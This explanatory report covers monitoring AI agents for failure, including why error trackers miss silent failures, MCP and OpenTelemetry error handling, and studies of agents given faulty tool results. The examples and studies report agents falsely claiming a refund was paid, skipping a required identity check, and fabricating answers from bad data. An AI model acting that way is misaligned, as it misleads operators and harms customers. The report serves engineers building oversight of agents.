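# Monitoring AI agents for failure, and what error tracking misses

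## How an AI agent acts through software, and what error tracking records

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. It may search a database, send an email, change a booking or pay out money. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. Because an agent acts on real systems, its operator needs to know when a run has gone wrong, and usually starts with the tools that software teams already have. The main one is error tracking software, which collects crashes, exceptions and failed requests, groups them and alerts someone.

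Error tracking covers loud failures, which produce an explicit error signal. A silent failure produces no such signal, or one that never reaches a person in usable form. An agent's action can also be harmful even if the call succeeds, because a harmful action is one that damages someone or goes beyond what the operator authorised.

### One tool call, there and back

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that issues refunds through an outside payment service. A customer writes that the kettle in her order arrived broken and asks for her 40 euros back.

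The shop's programmers have written a harness, the ordinary code that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results to it. The harness sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools, with a schema for each tool that gives its name and the arguments it takes. The model has no connection to the payment service. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other code carries out. Here the request might name the "create refund" tool and give an order number and an amount of 40 euros.

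The harness reads the tool's name and arguments from the model's output and runs the matching function, which sends a request to the payment service over HTTP, the web's protocol. The service returns a three-digit status code and usually a body with details, such as a refund number. The harness puts these into a message and sends the conversation back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes its answer to the customer. A tool call is one request for a tool, with its arguments and result. The trace is the stored record of the whole run (messages, tool calls, arguments, results and times). Shared conventions exist for formatting tool calls and traces, but the steps are much the same under all of them.

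Signs of trouble can arise at several points on this path. One is the status code, which comes from the payment service. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, the official list, gives codes from 200 to 299 to actions that the server "successfully received, understood, and accepted". Codes in the 400s mean that something is wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean that the server failed to fulfil a request that looked valid. A 200 therefore shows only that the service accepted the refund request, not whether anyone should have sent it. The HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor, defines the 500s as cases in which the server "is aware that it has erred" or cannot perform the request. It also provides code 422 for a request that has correct syntax but contains instructions the server could not process. The service can return 422 for a refund larger than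 the original payment, but only if its programmers wrote a check for that.

An exception is a signal raised inside a program, in this example mostly in the harness, that interrupts its normal course when something happens that it cannot handle, such as a dropped connection or no response within the time limit. It comes with a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at that moment. Many harnesses also raise an exception when they receive a status code in the 400s or 500s. A log line is a piece of text with a time on it, which the program writes when it reaches an instruction a programmer put in the code for that purpose. The shop and the payment service each keep their own logs, and the shop can normally read only its own.

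In an ordinary program, an unhandled exception ends the operation. An agent's harness often catches the exception and passes it to the model as text. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a weather service fails with status 500, the harness returns the error message marked as an error, and the model apologises to the user and suggests trying later. If a call lacks a required argument, Anthropic's models retry two or three times with corrections. For tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, the operator's code does not handle the error at all. The model can therefore work around a real error that never reaches the error tracker, unless the harness reports it separately.

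### What an error tracker does with an error

Microsoft has run one of the largest error trackers, Windows Error Reporting, since 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, a paper by its engineers, describes how it works. When a program crashes, code on the user's computer makes a label from the name of the program, the module at fault and the position in that module where execution stopped. Reports with the same label go into one "bucket", which ideally holds every report of a single bug and no others. Most reports consist of the label alone and add one to the bucket's count. If that is too little to diagnose the bug, the system can collect more data, up to a full copy of the computer's memory. Programmers work through the largest buckets first, and the system notifies them only when an unresolved bug has gathered enough reports.

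Current trackers follow the same sequence of capturing, grouping, counting and alerting. Sentry's *Grouping Issues* shows 718 events grouped as one issue because they share a fingerprint, an identifier that the tracker derives from the stack trace, exception type and message. Datadog's *Error Grouping* describes a similar scheme that uses the service, error class, message and topmost meaningful function in the stack trace. Trackers then alert a person, for example when a new issue appears or a count passes a limit.

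Grouping errors by where they occur in the code works less well for agents, because every tool call passes through the same few functions of the harness and failures with different causes can share a stack trace. Sentry checks the stack trace before the message, so a refund that fails because of a wrong order number could be grouped under the same issue as one that fails because of an unsupported currency. Operators can set their own fingerprints to separate such cases.

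### Why this works for ordinary programs, and what an agent changes

Error tracking has a good record with ordinary software. After extensive automated analysis of the Windows Vista code, programmers fixed 5,000 bugs that Windows Error Reporting found in test versions. Across several Microsoft products, bugs reported by the system were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to be fixed as bugs reported by people. The engineers who built the system attributed this to the internal detail in the automatic reports. These are their own figures, and they cover only faults that produced a signal.

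Error tracking works because the programmer of an ordinary program decides in advance what it will do and specifies which conditions count as faults. Before the shop had an agent, a clerk filled in a form on its refund page. The code looked up the order, stopped if nobody had confirmed the customer's identity, stopped if the amount exceeded the price, and otherwise paid the refund. Each stop could raise an exception. An assertion is a line of code that tests an invariant, a property that every correct result must have, so a violation proves a fault.

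Even so, many failures raise no error. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examined 747 randomly sampled bug reports describing possible production failures in nine widely used systems, mostly databases and file stores. On average, 39% of these failures were silent, meaning the system broke one of its own guarantees but kept running without a crash, timeout, error code or exception. The share ranged from 57% in ElasticSearch to 20% in MongoDB, which leaves assertions on in released versions and so turns many wrong results into crashes. The true share may well be higher, since bugs that nobody notices are not reported. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, makes the same point about its own field, where a silent fault can drop part of a conversation or substitute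 a cheaper model while every health check passes.

Silent failures in ordinary software are easier to catch because somebody has usually written down the rule they break. In 87% of the 109 silent failures that Lou, Jing and Huang examined closely, the rule was in the interface specification, the documentation or the user's configuration. Programmers can turn such rules into checks that run continuously. In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) generated these checks from developers' existing tests, and the checks caught 15 of 20 real silent failures that the researchers reproduced.

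According to Anthropic, the operator specifies which operations are available and what shape their inputs and outputs take, and the model determines when and how to call them. The agent's sequence of actions is therefore not in the code. The schema for "create refund" can require an order number and a positive amount, and ordinary code can enforce both. But whether the shop owes this customer this refund depends on her message, on what the model looked up earlier and on the shop's policy, which may exist only as prose in the model's instructions. The old refund page could not skip the identity check, but the check is now a tool that the model may or may not call.

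Developers can move some of these rules back into code. For example, the refund function could raise an error unless the shop's database holds a completed identity check, so that error tracking can record a skipped check. But this works only for rules that someone foresaw and could state exactly, and operators use agents largely for work they cannot fully specify in advance.

### Five refunds

In each of the following five runs of the invented agent, the customer should receive 40 euros, and the shop's rules require an identity check before any refund.

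- **Run A.** The agent calls the payment service and the service times out. The harness raises an exception and the run ends. The refund has not gone through, and the customer waits until an employee sees the alert and pays her by hand.
- **Run B.** The agent queries the refundable amount and names the kettle in a field called "item". The service ignores that field and returns the figure for the whole order, 120 euros, with status 200. The agent refunds 120 euros.
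- **Run C.** The agent tells the customer that her refund is on its way. It never called the refund tool. This is a false success: the agent says the task is done, and the state of the outside system shows that it is not.
- **Run D.** The right customer receives the right amount, but the agent skipped the identity check. This is a corrupt success: the end state is right, but the agent broke a rule or left out a required check on the way.
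- **Run E.** Two customers share a surname. The agent picks the wrong one's order and sends a valid request, and the service pays 40 euros to a stranger.

Only run A raises an error. Errors also occur in runs that succeed. For example, the payment service might be briefly overloaded and return status 503 ("service unavailable"), which may include a suggested waiting time. The harness waits two seconds, tries again and succeeds. The tracker still records an error, even though the customer has received her money.

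| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | Run A: the service times out and the customer goes unpaid | The overloaded service: the second attempt succeeds |
| **No error** | Run B: 120 euros instead of 40<br>Run C: a refund that exists only in the agent's message<br>Run D: no identity check<br>Run E: payment to a stranger | An ordinary correct refund |

Run D is listed under "harm", although nobody lost money, because the agent went beyond what the shop had authorised. If the agent were dealing with an impostor, the same omission would lead it to pay them.

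An error tracker shows the top row of this table, but the operator wants to know what is in the left-hand column. Harmless retries also matter because they can add unnecessary alerts. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, warns that people who receive too many alerts start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. It also counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, and says that only an end-to-end test of the whole system can detect it.

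That advice would help with run B, where a known order with a known answer would expose the ignored field. The other silent runs need different evidence. To find the missing refund in run C, someone has to compare the agent's last message with the trace or with the payment service's records. For the skipped check in run D, the trace is enough if the reader knows the shop's rule. The trace of run E may contain only valid calls, so to find the mistake, someone has to compare the trace with the identity of the customer who wrote in.

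### Gray failure

Engineers called much of this "gray failure" before agents existed. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They defined a system as being in gray failure when at least one application that uses it observes that it is unhealthy, while the system's own health monitor observes that it is healthy. In their simplest example, the part of a server that handles requests is stuck, but another part still sends regular "heartbeat" signals. Clients get no service, but the failure detector reports nothing wrong because it relies on heartbeats.

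In one of their real cases, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had lost most of their network connection, for instance through a faulty driver. The program monitoring them still received their heartbeats, because these came through another program on the same physical host, by a local route that did not use the broken network. No recovery began until a user complained.

Huang and colleagues also drew a two-by-two table comparing what the application observes with what the observer observes. If the customer stands in for the application and the error tracker for the observer, run C is a gray failure, because the customer waits for money that does not come while the tracker shows no errors. Run E is one too, once the customer who should have received the money complains. In runs B and D, the customers have little reason to complain, since one receives 120 euros for a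 40-euro kettle and the other gets exactly what she asked for. If the customer does not complain and the tracker shows no errors, the run falls in the cell that Huang and colleagues label as no failure. An operator who relies on complaints to catch what the error tracker misses will therefore miss these runs.

Gray failures often grow. A memory leak starts as a minor fault, then slows the service for users and finally brings it down, at which point the detector registers it. But an agent's payment to the wrong person is complete when it is made and never turns into a crash. Some remedies for gray failures also apply to agents. Huang and colleagues recommend measurements that approximate what users experience, and Huang later presented Panorama, which turns the components of a large system into observers. For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent is a read-back, a separate query after each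 payment to check whether the change took place.

Research on agents has taken up this idea. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one production agent system, traces the idea of silent failure back to gray failure. It finds that two of its five classes, swallowed errors and omitted operations, would be familiar from the older work. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for a newer kind of failure, which it links to language models, in which the observer receives a counterfeit signal rather than no signal. Run C failed this way. A stuck server eventually exceeds a time limit, but the agent's message about a nonexistent refund reads the same as the message from a run that paid one.

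## Recording errors and getting them to someone who can act

An employee learned of Run A, the refund that timed out, because the harness let the exception end the run. If the harness instead passes the exception to the model, the operator has to make sure a copy also reaches the tracker, with enough detail for someone to fix the cause.

### What to record

For every tool call, the operator should store:

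- the tool's name, its arguments, the start time and the duration
- the HTTP status code, if there is one, and any failure flag inside the result
- an error type, meaning a short label from a fixed list, such as "timeout" or "expired credential"
- the original error message, including the body of the outside service's response
- the attempt number, because a refund that timed out may still have gone through, and a retry may pay it twice
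- whether the tool and arguments are the same as in the previous call

For every run, the operator should store:

- an identifier that all calls in the run share
- the version of the agent and the name of the model that answered
- the number of tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) and the cost
- how the run ended: the agent finished, gave up, handed over to a person or hit a limit

The error type and the message need separate fields because a tracker counts errors by type, while the person who fixes the fault needs the message. Messages often contain an order number or a time, so a tracker that counted by message would treat repeats of the same error as new.

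Repeated calls and cost are on the list because an agent can get stuck without raising an error. It might run the same search twenty times and receive an empty list with status 200 each time. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, published a post by a team that has run agents in production for months. The team treats cost as its earliest warning, since a sudden rise almost always came from a bug such as a loop, a wrong choice of model or a conversation history that kept growing. This is one team's experience, without published figures, but cost is easy to measure, and measuring it doesn't require judging what the agent was doing.

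The same team sends its traces in the background, in batches, so that tracing doesn't delay tool calls. If the trace store is down, the operator loses some records but the agent keeps working. This is reasonable for a search, but less so for a refund, where the lost record may be the only evidence of who received the money. The team also keeps an append-only log of every tool call, with sensitive data removed before each entry is written. For payments and deletions, an operator could require the log entry to be written before the call goes out.

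### Two kinds of error in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. An MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the harness calls them. The two exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a format whose responses contain either a "result" or an "error" field.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error means that the request was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist, or that the server broke down. The server then fills the "error" field with a numeric code and a message. A tool execution error means that the server could read the request but the tool could not do the job, for example because an outside service was down, a value was out of range or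 the request broke a business rule. The server then returns an ordinary result that contains the error text, with the "isError" flag set to true.

This arrangement lets the model correct itself. In the specification's example, a travel tool rejects a departure date in the past, and the error text includes today's date so that the model can choose another. Under the specification, clients should pass tool execution errors to the model and may pass on protocol errors too, although the model is less likely to be able to fix those. But monitoring software that looks only for the "error" field will count the rejected booking as a success.

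The official Model Context Protocol libraries apply the same rule to exceptions. The TypeScript library catches any exception a tool's code raises and returns a normal result with the flag set and the exception's message as its text, according to the library's documentation, *Errors*. The only exception that escapes is one that asks the user to open a web page. A tracker on the server that records only unhandled exceptions will therefore receive nothing, however often the tool fails. The C# library's documentation likewise tells developers to report failed service calls and invalid input inside the result.

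The distinction between protocol errors and tool execution errors matters for alerts. Suppose the programmers of the refund tool rename the parameter "amount" to "amount_cents", and the agent keeps sending the old name. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol specification listed invalid arguments as protocol errors. The current version follows a proposal that reclassified every failed check of a tool's arguments as a tool execution error. An alert rule for protocol errors could therefore stop catching this fault after an upgrade.

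Operators can report these errors to the tracker from either side of the connection. On the server, the tool's code can report the exception before the library catches it, which preserves the stack trace. In the harness, a few lines of code can check the flag on every result and send an event to the tracker when the flag is true. The harness check doesn't provide a stack trace, but it also works for servers that belong to someone else.

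The specification offers another simple check. A tool can declare an output schema, which describes the form of its results, and clients should compare each result with it. If the payment service starts returning the refundable amount as text instead of a number, the check produces an error. It would not have stopped run B, because 120 euros is a valid amount.

### One failed refund, layer by layer

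Suppose the key that identifies the shop to the payment service has expired. A customer asks for her 40 euros, and the agent calls "create refund" through an MCP server that the shop runs. This is what each part of the system then has:

| Layer | What it has |
|---|---|
| Payment service | A refused request with status 401 ("unauthorized") and a body explaining that the key has expired |
| Refund tool on the MCP server | An exception with a stack trace, which the library catches |
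| Web connection between server and harness | A normal response, usually with status 200 |
| MCP message | A result with the text "Refund failed: 401" and "isError" set to true |
| Trace | A completed tool call, with an error mark only if the tracing code checks the flag |
| Error tracker | Nothing, unless the server or the harness reports the failure separately |
| Model | The text "Refund failed: 401" |
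| Customer | An apology and a suggestion to try again later |

Every customer who asks for a refund will get the same apology until someone renews the key. The employee who could renew it hasn't been alerted, and the refund tool discarded the response body that explained the error when it shortened the message to "401".

This mistake has occurred in tracing software. In November 2025, jboolean (2025) submitted a correction to Datadog's tracer, which had not marked tool calls as errors when the failure was inside the result. In *OTEL*, a bug report on the MCP library FastMCP, the developer strawgate described how FastMCP's client closed its record of the call before turning the flag into an exception, so the record never showed a failure. The server side recorded the exception twice. One failed call could therefore appear as no errors on the client and two on the server, and an operator who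 compared the two error rates would not have trusted either.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and measurements, so one company's tools can read what another's recorded. A trace is made up of spans, each of which is the timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. A span can contain other spans.

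OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies the fields a span should have when an agent runs. An error type is mandatory if the operation ended in an error. The conventions recommend recording token counts and the reason the model stopped, and call for the agent's version and a conversation identifier where these exist. According to strawgate, the separate conventions for MCP set the error type to the JSON-RPC code for a protocol error and to "tool_error" when a result has the failure flag. The expired key would therefore show up as an error in any trace that followed the conventions. FastMCP did not set this field at the time of strawgate's report.

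Operators have to switch on the recording of message content, which a later version of the OpenTelemetry conventions warns is likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. Without message content, a trace can still expose run D, because the identity check would be missing from the list of tools that ran. For run C, the trace would show that no refund call took place, but not the message in which the agent promised the money. Runs B and E would look like correct refunds, since only the arguments and results of the tool calls show how much the agent paid and to whom. An operator who leaves message content off for privacy reasons should at least record a few arguments, such as the amount and the order number.

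These conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company's review, the MCP conventions were added in version 1.39, and version 1.41 introduced a rule that a tool span's name must include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the project's site, directs readers to a separate repository for everything on generative AI. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and says the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Its contents have the status "Development". Wang also notes that the spans appear only if the framework or added code produces them.

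Renaming a field can disable an alert without anyone noticing. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry semantic conventions, for example, replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A chart that still counts errors under the old name shows zero, as if there were no errors. After each upgrade, someone should deliberately make a tool call fail and check that the error reaches the tracker.

### Which errors should alert a person

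Many of the failures that stop an agent are ordinary software faults that produce clear errors, and error tracking is the best tool an operator has for catching them. When a key expires, it can report the exact cause after the first failed call, so the operator doesn't have to hear about the problem from customers. It adds very little overhead, and nobody has to judge whether the agent behaved well.

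| Failure | Usual signal | When to alert someone |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of an outside service | Timeouts or status codes in the 500s | When retries have failed in several runs within a few minutes |
| Rate limit (a cap on requests per minute or day) | Status 429 | When runs fail or customers wait too long because of it |
| Expired credential | Status 401 | At the first failure |
| Renamed parameter | A rejected argument | When several runs fail on the same argument, or at the first failure after an update |
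| Missing tool | "Unknown tool" | At the first failure if the tool should exist |
| Loop | Identical consecutive calls, or unusual cost | After an automatic limit has stopped the run |

Whether to alert someone depends mainly on whether the fault will go away by itself. A single 503 followed by a successful retry belongs in the record but should not wake anyone. An expired key will keep causing failures until someone replaces it, so waiting for ten failures before alerting someone just leaves ten customers without their money.

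For an unknown tool, the rule has to use the tool's name. A model sometimes requests a tool that never existed, and this mistake by the model usually affects one run. If many runs fail on a tool that worked yesterday, someone has probably removed or renamed it. The numeric code isn't enough to identify an unknown tool, because the example in the Model Context Protocol specification uses -32602, which the TypeScript library's documentation lists for wrong parameters in general.

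The team writing for CNCF warns that an agent in a tight loop can use up its budget in seconds, before an alert reaches anyone. The team therefore sets fixed limits on the number of steps and on calls per tool, and blocks identical consecutive calls. It uses alerts for slower problems, sending one when a session costs more than a chosen multiple of that agent's recent average. It also measures how long agents wait for a person's approval, because an agent whose request goes unanswered is stuck even though it hasn't failed.

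An alert should go to someone who can fix the fault. Only an employee with access to the shop's payment account can renew the key, while an alert about a renamed parameter should go to the programmers. The message should contain the tool, the error type, the original error text, the number of affected runs and a link to one trace. It should also list the affected customers, because renewing the key does not pay the refunds that already failed. The base rate of bad runs partly determines how sensitive the alert rules can be.

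Studies of production failures support this case for the systems underneath an agent. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) analysed 156 high-severity incidents in services that run language models and sorted them into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that executes the model) and operations. According to *When Errors Become Narratives*, such incidents are easy to notice because they make services unavailable or slow. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models. It traced the main reliability problems to the models' environment, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models themselves.

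Neither count can measure how many failures are silent, because both depend largely on someone noticing a failure. The study of 156 incidents also used only aggregated operational data and processed no prompts or answers, so a fluent wrong answer could not have appeared in it.

### Twenty-two silent incidents in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives*, by the independent researcher Wei Wu, describes a personal-assistant agent. The agent has run on a single computer since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses eight model providers and sends its results over messaging services. By June the system had 4,286 unit tests, each covering a small piece of code, and 827 other checks that ran every day.

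The study covers 22 incidents from 9 April to 2 June 2026. In each of them the system had a fault while every automated indicator was green, for periods of between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorts them by the way in which the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A standard command behaved differently on the production computer and killed the monitoring script for seven days |
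| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An alert reached a person without the cause of the failure |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Omitted steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

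The diluted alert concerned an evening digest that failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider had become unavailable, and the system had switched to a substitute whose free quota the daytime jobs had already used up. The substitute's response explained this, but an adapter, the program that talks to the providers, wrapped the response in a general 502 error. A proxy then read only the error's short description and ignored the body, which contained the explanation. The program that had requested the digest kept only the error code and its standard name. Each step was reasonable on its own, but the person who received the alert could not tell from it that the quota was the problem. Copying the original response body into the error record would have been enough to show the cause.

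In another case, the monitoring itself had stopped working. The program that ran the daily checks looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but for 67 checks the code was in a field with a different name. Every day for months, the program ran an empty string for each of these checks, which raised no error, and counted it as a pass. At another point, the summary counted checks that had failed but not those that had crashed, so it reported that all invariants held when many checks had crashed.

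The fabricated news analysis began with a single malformed character in text the agent had collected from the web. The character interrupted a program that was writing a request to a model, and the adapter rejected the incomplete request with status 400. The program logged the error, but its log messages went to the same output stream as its data. The next program treated everything in that stream as findings and stored the error messages with the rest. A model then received the findings and instructions to look for patterns across subjects. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open AI models, and the system sent the analysis to the user in a routine digest.

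Wu's most important correction was a single redirection operator that sent log messages to a separate stream. MCP also passes error text to a model, by design, but with a flag that identifies it as an error. In the system Wu corrected, the text had lost every such mark before it reached the model. A harness can cause the same problem if it copies only the text of a tool's result into a summary or memory file.

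Alerts can also fail to reach a person. During a nine-hour outage of the gateway that carried the agent's messages, three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours suppressed both notification channels, including the one for emergencies. A program meant to keep the gateway running wrote a warning to its log but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway worked. Wu concluded that an alert must never depend on the component whose failure it reports, and gave gateway alerts a separate route.

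The failure that went unnoticed longest, for 60 days, affected backups to an external disk. The operating system denied the scheduled backup program the access it needed. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that investigators took to mean nothing was wrong. The tools now record denied access separately from an empty result. Similarly, when an agent operator searches for past errors and finds none, there may have been no errors, or the search may have lacked permission to read the log.

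In the 13-hour incident, the agent itself caused the silence, without any tool call failing. After finishing a task, it wrote some notes to a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software reserved that file for control purposes, and any text in it made the model answer each message with a fixed token meaning that nothing needed attention. The gateway removed this token before delivery, as designed, so the user got an empty reply to every message.

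### Who found the failures, and what the checks were worth

A person found about 70% of the failures by reading what the system had sent and noticing, for example, that a digest was shallow or had not arrived. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to look at the output as a user would, with no programming allowed. A language model now also reviews the previous day's messages. It has found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in the reviewing program itself, but it once reported that a complete text was cut off.

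Partway through the study, the operators reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the daily checks in place before each one could have caught it. The checks could not have caught any of them, although in two cases they could have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. The operators judged that the checks they added afterwards would at least partly prevent the same kind of failure from recurring in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu therefore regards such audits as a way to prevent repeat failures and expects new kinds of failure to be found in other ways.

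The result of 0 out of 15 makes the checks look worse than they are, because the study included an incident only if it reached production and every automated indicator stayed green for a time. This rule excluded any fault that a check caught early, so a score near zero was to be expected. The finding that 12 of the failures were outside what the checks covered is more informative, because more careful work on the existing checks would not have caught them.

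The selection limits the other figures too. Obvious crashes got no incident report, so the study cannot show what share of all failures was silent. It also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, some of which may already have lasted longer than 60 days. Wu acknowledges that the 70% is a rough estimate from one system with an unusually attentive operator. The people who classified the incidents also ran the system, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, which co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper. No independent person repeated the classification. The case histories are more reliable than the percentages, because they describe mechanisms that readers can look for in other systems, and the incident reports and code are public.

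### Breaking things on purpose to test the checks

A practice that Wu calls sabotage validation exposed the 67 empty checks. Whoever adds a check must deliberately create the fault it is meant to catch, confirm that the check reports it, and then remove the fault. One new check passed when it should have failed, and investigating why led to the misnamed field. The practice also exposed checks that searched the code for a forbidden phrase and found only their own copy of it, and tests whose sample data contained the same wrong assumption as the program.

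This is a form of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault to see how a system responds, used here to test the monitoring. The operators also tried 16 kinds of damage on the live system's code, ten from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks eventually caught all 16, but only after the operators added new checks in response to the first attempts. The final score therefore shows that the known gaps are closed, but not how well the checks would catch new kinds of damage.

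For the refund agent, most of the loud failures in the table of alert rules are easy to stage in a test copy of the system. An employee can revoke the test key, rename a parameter, remove a tool or make a search return the same empty list until the agent repeats itself. The test should end when the person who is supposed to get the alert confirms that it arrived and that they could tell what to do. A test that ends when the event appears in the tracker will miss faults such as the filter for quiet hours. Repeating the test at night and at weekends is also useful, because different rules often apply then.

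### When code suppresses its own exceptions

Programmers can also write code that suppresses errors, commonly by catching every exception and continuing as though nothing had happened. Sometimes they have a good reason, such as keeping a minor feature from crashing the whole program. AI agents now write a good deal of software, including harnesses and tools for other agents, so it matters whether they use this pattern more often than people do.

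One case comes from Wu's system, whose code Claude helped write. An automated tool inserted a new validation step into eight scripts but left out a line the step needed to run. All eight scripts raised an exception, but each had a "fail-open" guard, which lets a program continue when a check breaks, so they skipped the validation and carried on. Every test passed. The operators had fixed the same omission elsewhere two days earlier but had not yet turned the lesson into a rule.

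The case shows how one suppressed exception can spread when a machine makes the same edit in many places. We can't conclude from it that AI-written code suppresses more exceptions than human-written code, because the study has no human-written system for comparison and does not attribute the guard to either Claude or a person. One attempted fix made things worse, because a new helper for retrying failed commands passed on its exit codes in a way that stopped about twenty scripts midway without any message.

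Automatically searching the whole codebase for a pattern that had caused trouble worked better. By the end of the study the operators had 14 such scanners, including one that checks for missing lines of the kind that disabled the eight validations. None of the faults covered by a scanner had recurred by then, though at most a few weeks had passed. Operators of other agents can scan for guards that catch an exception without reporting it. A guard can still let the run continue if it first sends the exception to the tracker.

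## What agents do with wrong data that arrives without an error

In run B, the error tracker had nothing to record, but the agent had seen both the 40 euros the customer asked for and the 120 the payment service returned. If agents reliably noticed such mismatches, operators could use the agent itself to detect silent failures.

Researchers use fault injection to test how agents handle wrong data. They put a wrong value into a tool's result with no sign of an error. These experiments don't measure how often real services return wrong values.

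### A broken calculator

The finding that language models trust faulty tools too much dates to *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5) on 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave them the output of a calculator that was always wrong. The output had a changed digit, the wrong number of digits or the wrong sign. The models tended to copy the wrong number, sometimes with an invented justification, and often did much worse than without a calculator.

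A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of the models. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%. Models also did well when they only had to accept or reject an output, with GPT-4 judging more than 90% of outputs correctly.

But a calculator is an easy case, because the model can often do the sum itself, and the models caught more errors in problems they could solve. An agent usually calls a service because it doesn't know the answer. Sun and colleagues also asked the models about one output at a time, while an agent has to notice a wrong value during a longer task.

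### How often agents notice during a task

Kraishan (2026) tested six models as agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, using 24 tasks from a public benchmark of tool use. The tasks involve simulated services such as travel booking, share trading and a file system, and a typical task has five user requests. The models form three pairs, each with one reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3.

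Each trial had one fault or none. Three faults produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth kept the result's format but changed its content, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Later calls returned correct values, so an agent that repeated the call could recover. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

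A language model then read one tool call from each trial, along with its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This LLM judge was not told whether the trial contained a fault. It agreed with a human's labels in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both rated.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
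| An explicit error | 91.3% | 88.3 to 94.1% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 45.7 to 71.2% |
| A correct result | 26.8% | 17.8 to 36.5% |

The three explicit errors had almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though they require different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of the result.

The agents objected to 26.8% of correct results (last row of the table), so some of their objections to wrong values will also have been for unrelated reasons. The second row, in which they objected to well over half of the wrong values, therefore overstates how many they caught. Compared with the 26.8% baseline, a wrong value raised the objection rate by 32 percentage points and an explicit error raised it by 64.5. If unrelated objections are equally common whether or not the result is wrong, the agents recognised only about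 44% of the wrong values, compared with about 88% of the explicit errors.

Given this baseline, an agent's objections would also work poorly as an alarm. If one result in 100 were wrong, then out of 10,000 results the agents would flag about 59 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about one flag in 46 would point to a wrong value.

Of these faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate, to 39.9%. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the simulated services ended in the same state as in a separate fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs ended in matching states only 63.3% of the time, so the 60.4% for trials with a wrong value is within normal variation. However, this measure doesn't cover what the agent told the user, so it misses a wrong value that the agent read and passed on. In run B, the mistake would have changed the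 end state too, because the agent used the figure it had read as the amount to pay.

After receiving a wrong value, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 22.2% of trials, but they repeated the same arguments in only 0.8%. Most of these sequences were retries with changed arguments rather than loops, so a rule that blocks identical consecutive calls would miss nearly all of them.

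### Fabricated answers and silent ingestion

An agent that misses a fault may still reach the right answer by another route, or it may give the user a wrong one. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured which happened in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They built 30 tasks on real files, small databases and a local web server, and gave every task an alternative route to the answer. They injected nine types of fault into runs by four agents, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

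Claude Opus 5.5 graded the final answers of the 2,100 faulted runs against the known correct answers. It labeled each one correct, fabricated (it asserted a wrong or unsupported value) or an honest failure (the agent reported that the data was unavailable, or gave no result). In a separate check of 216 sampled runs, two other models agreed with each other on 94% of the grades.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
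|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
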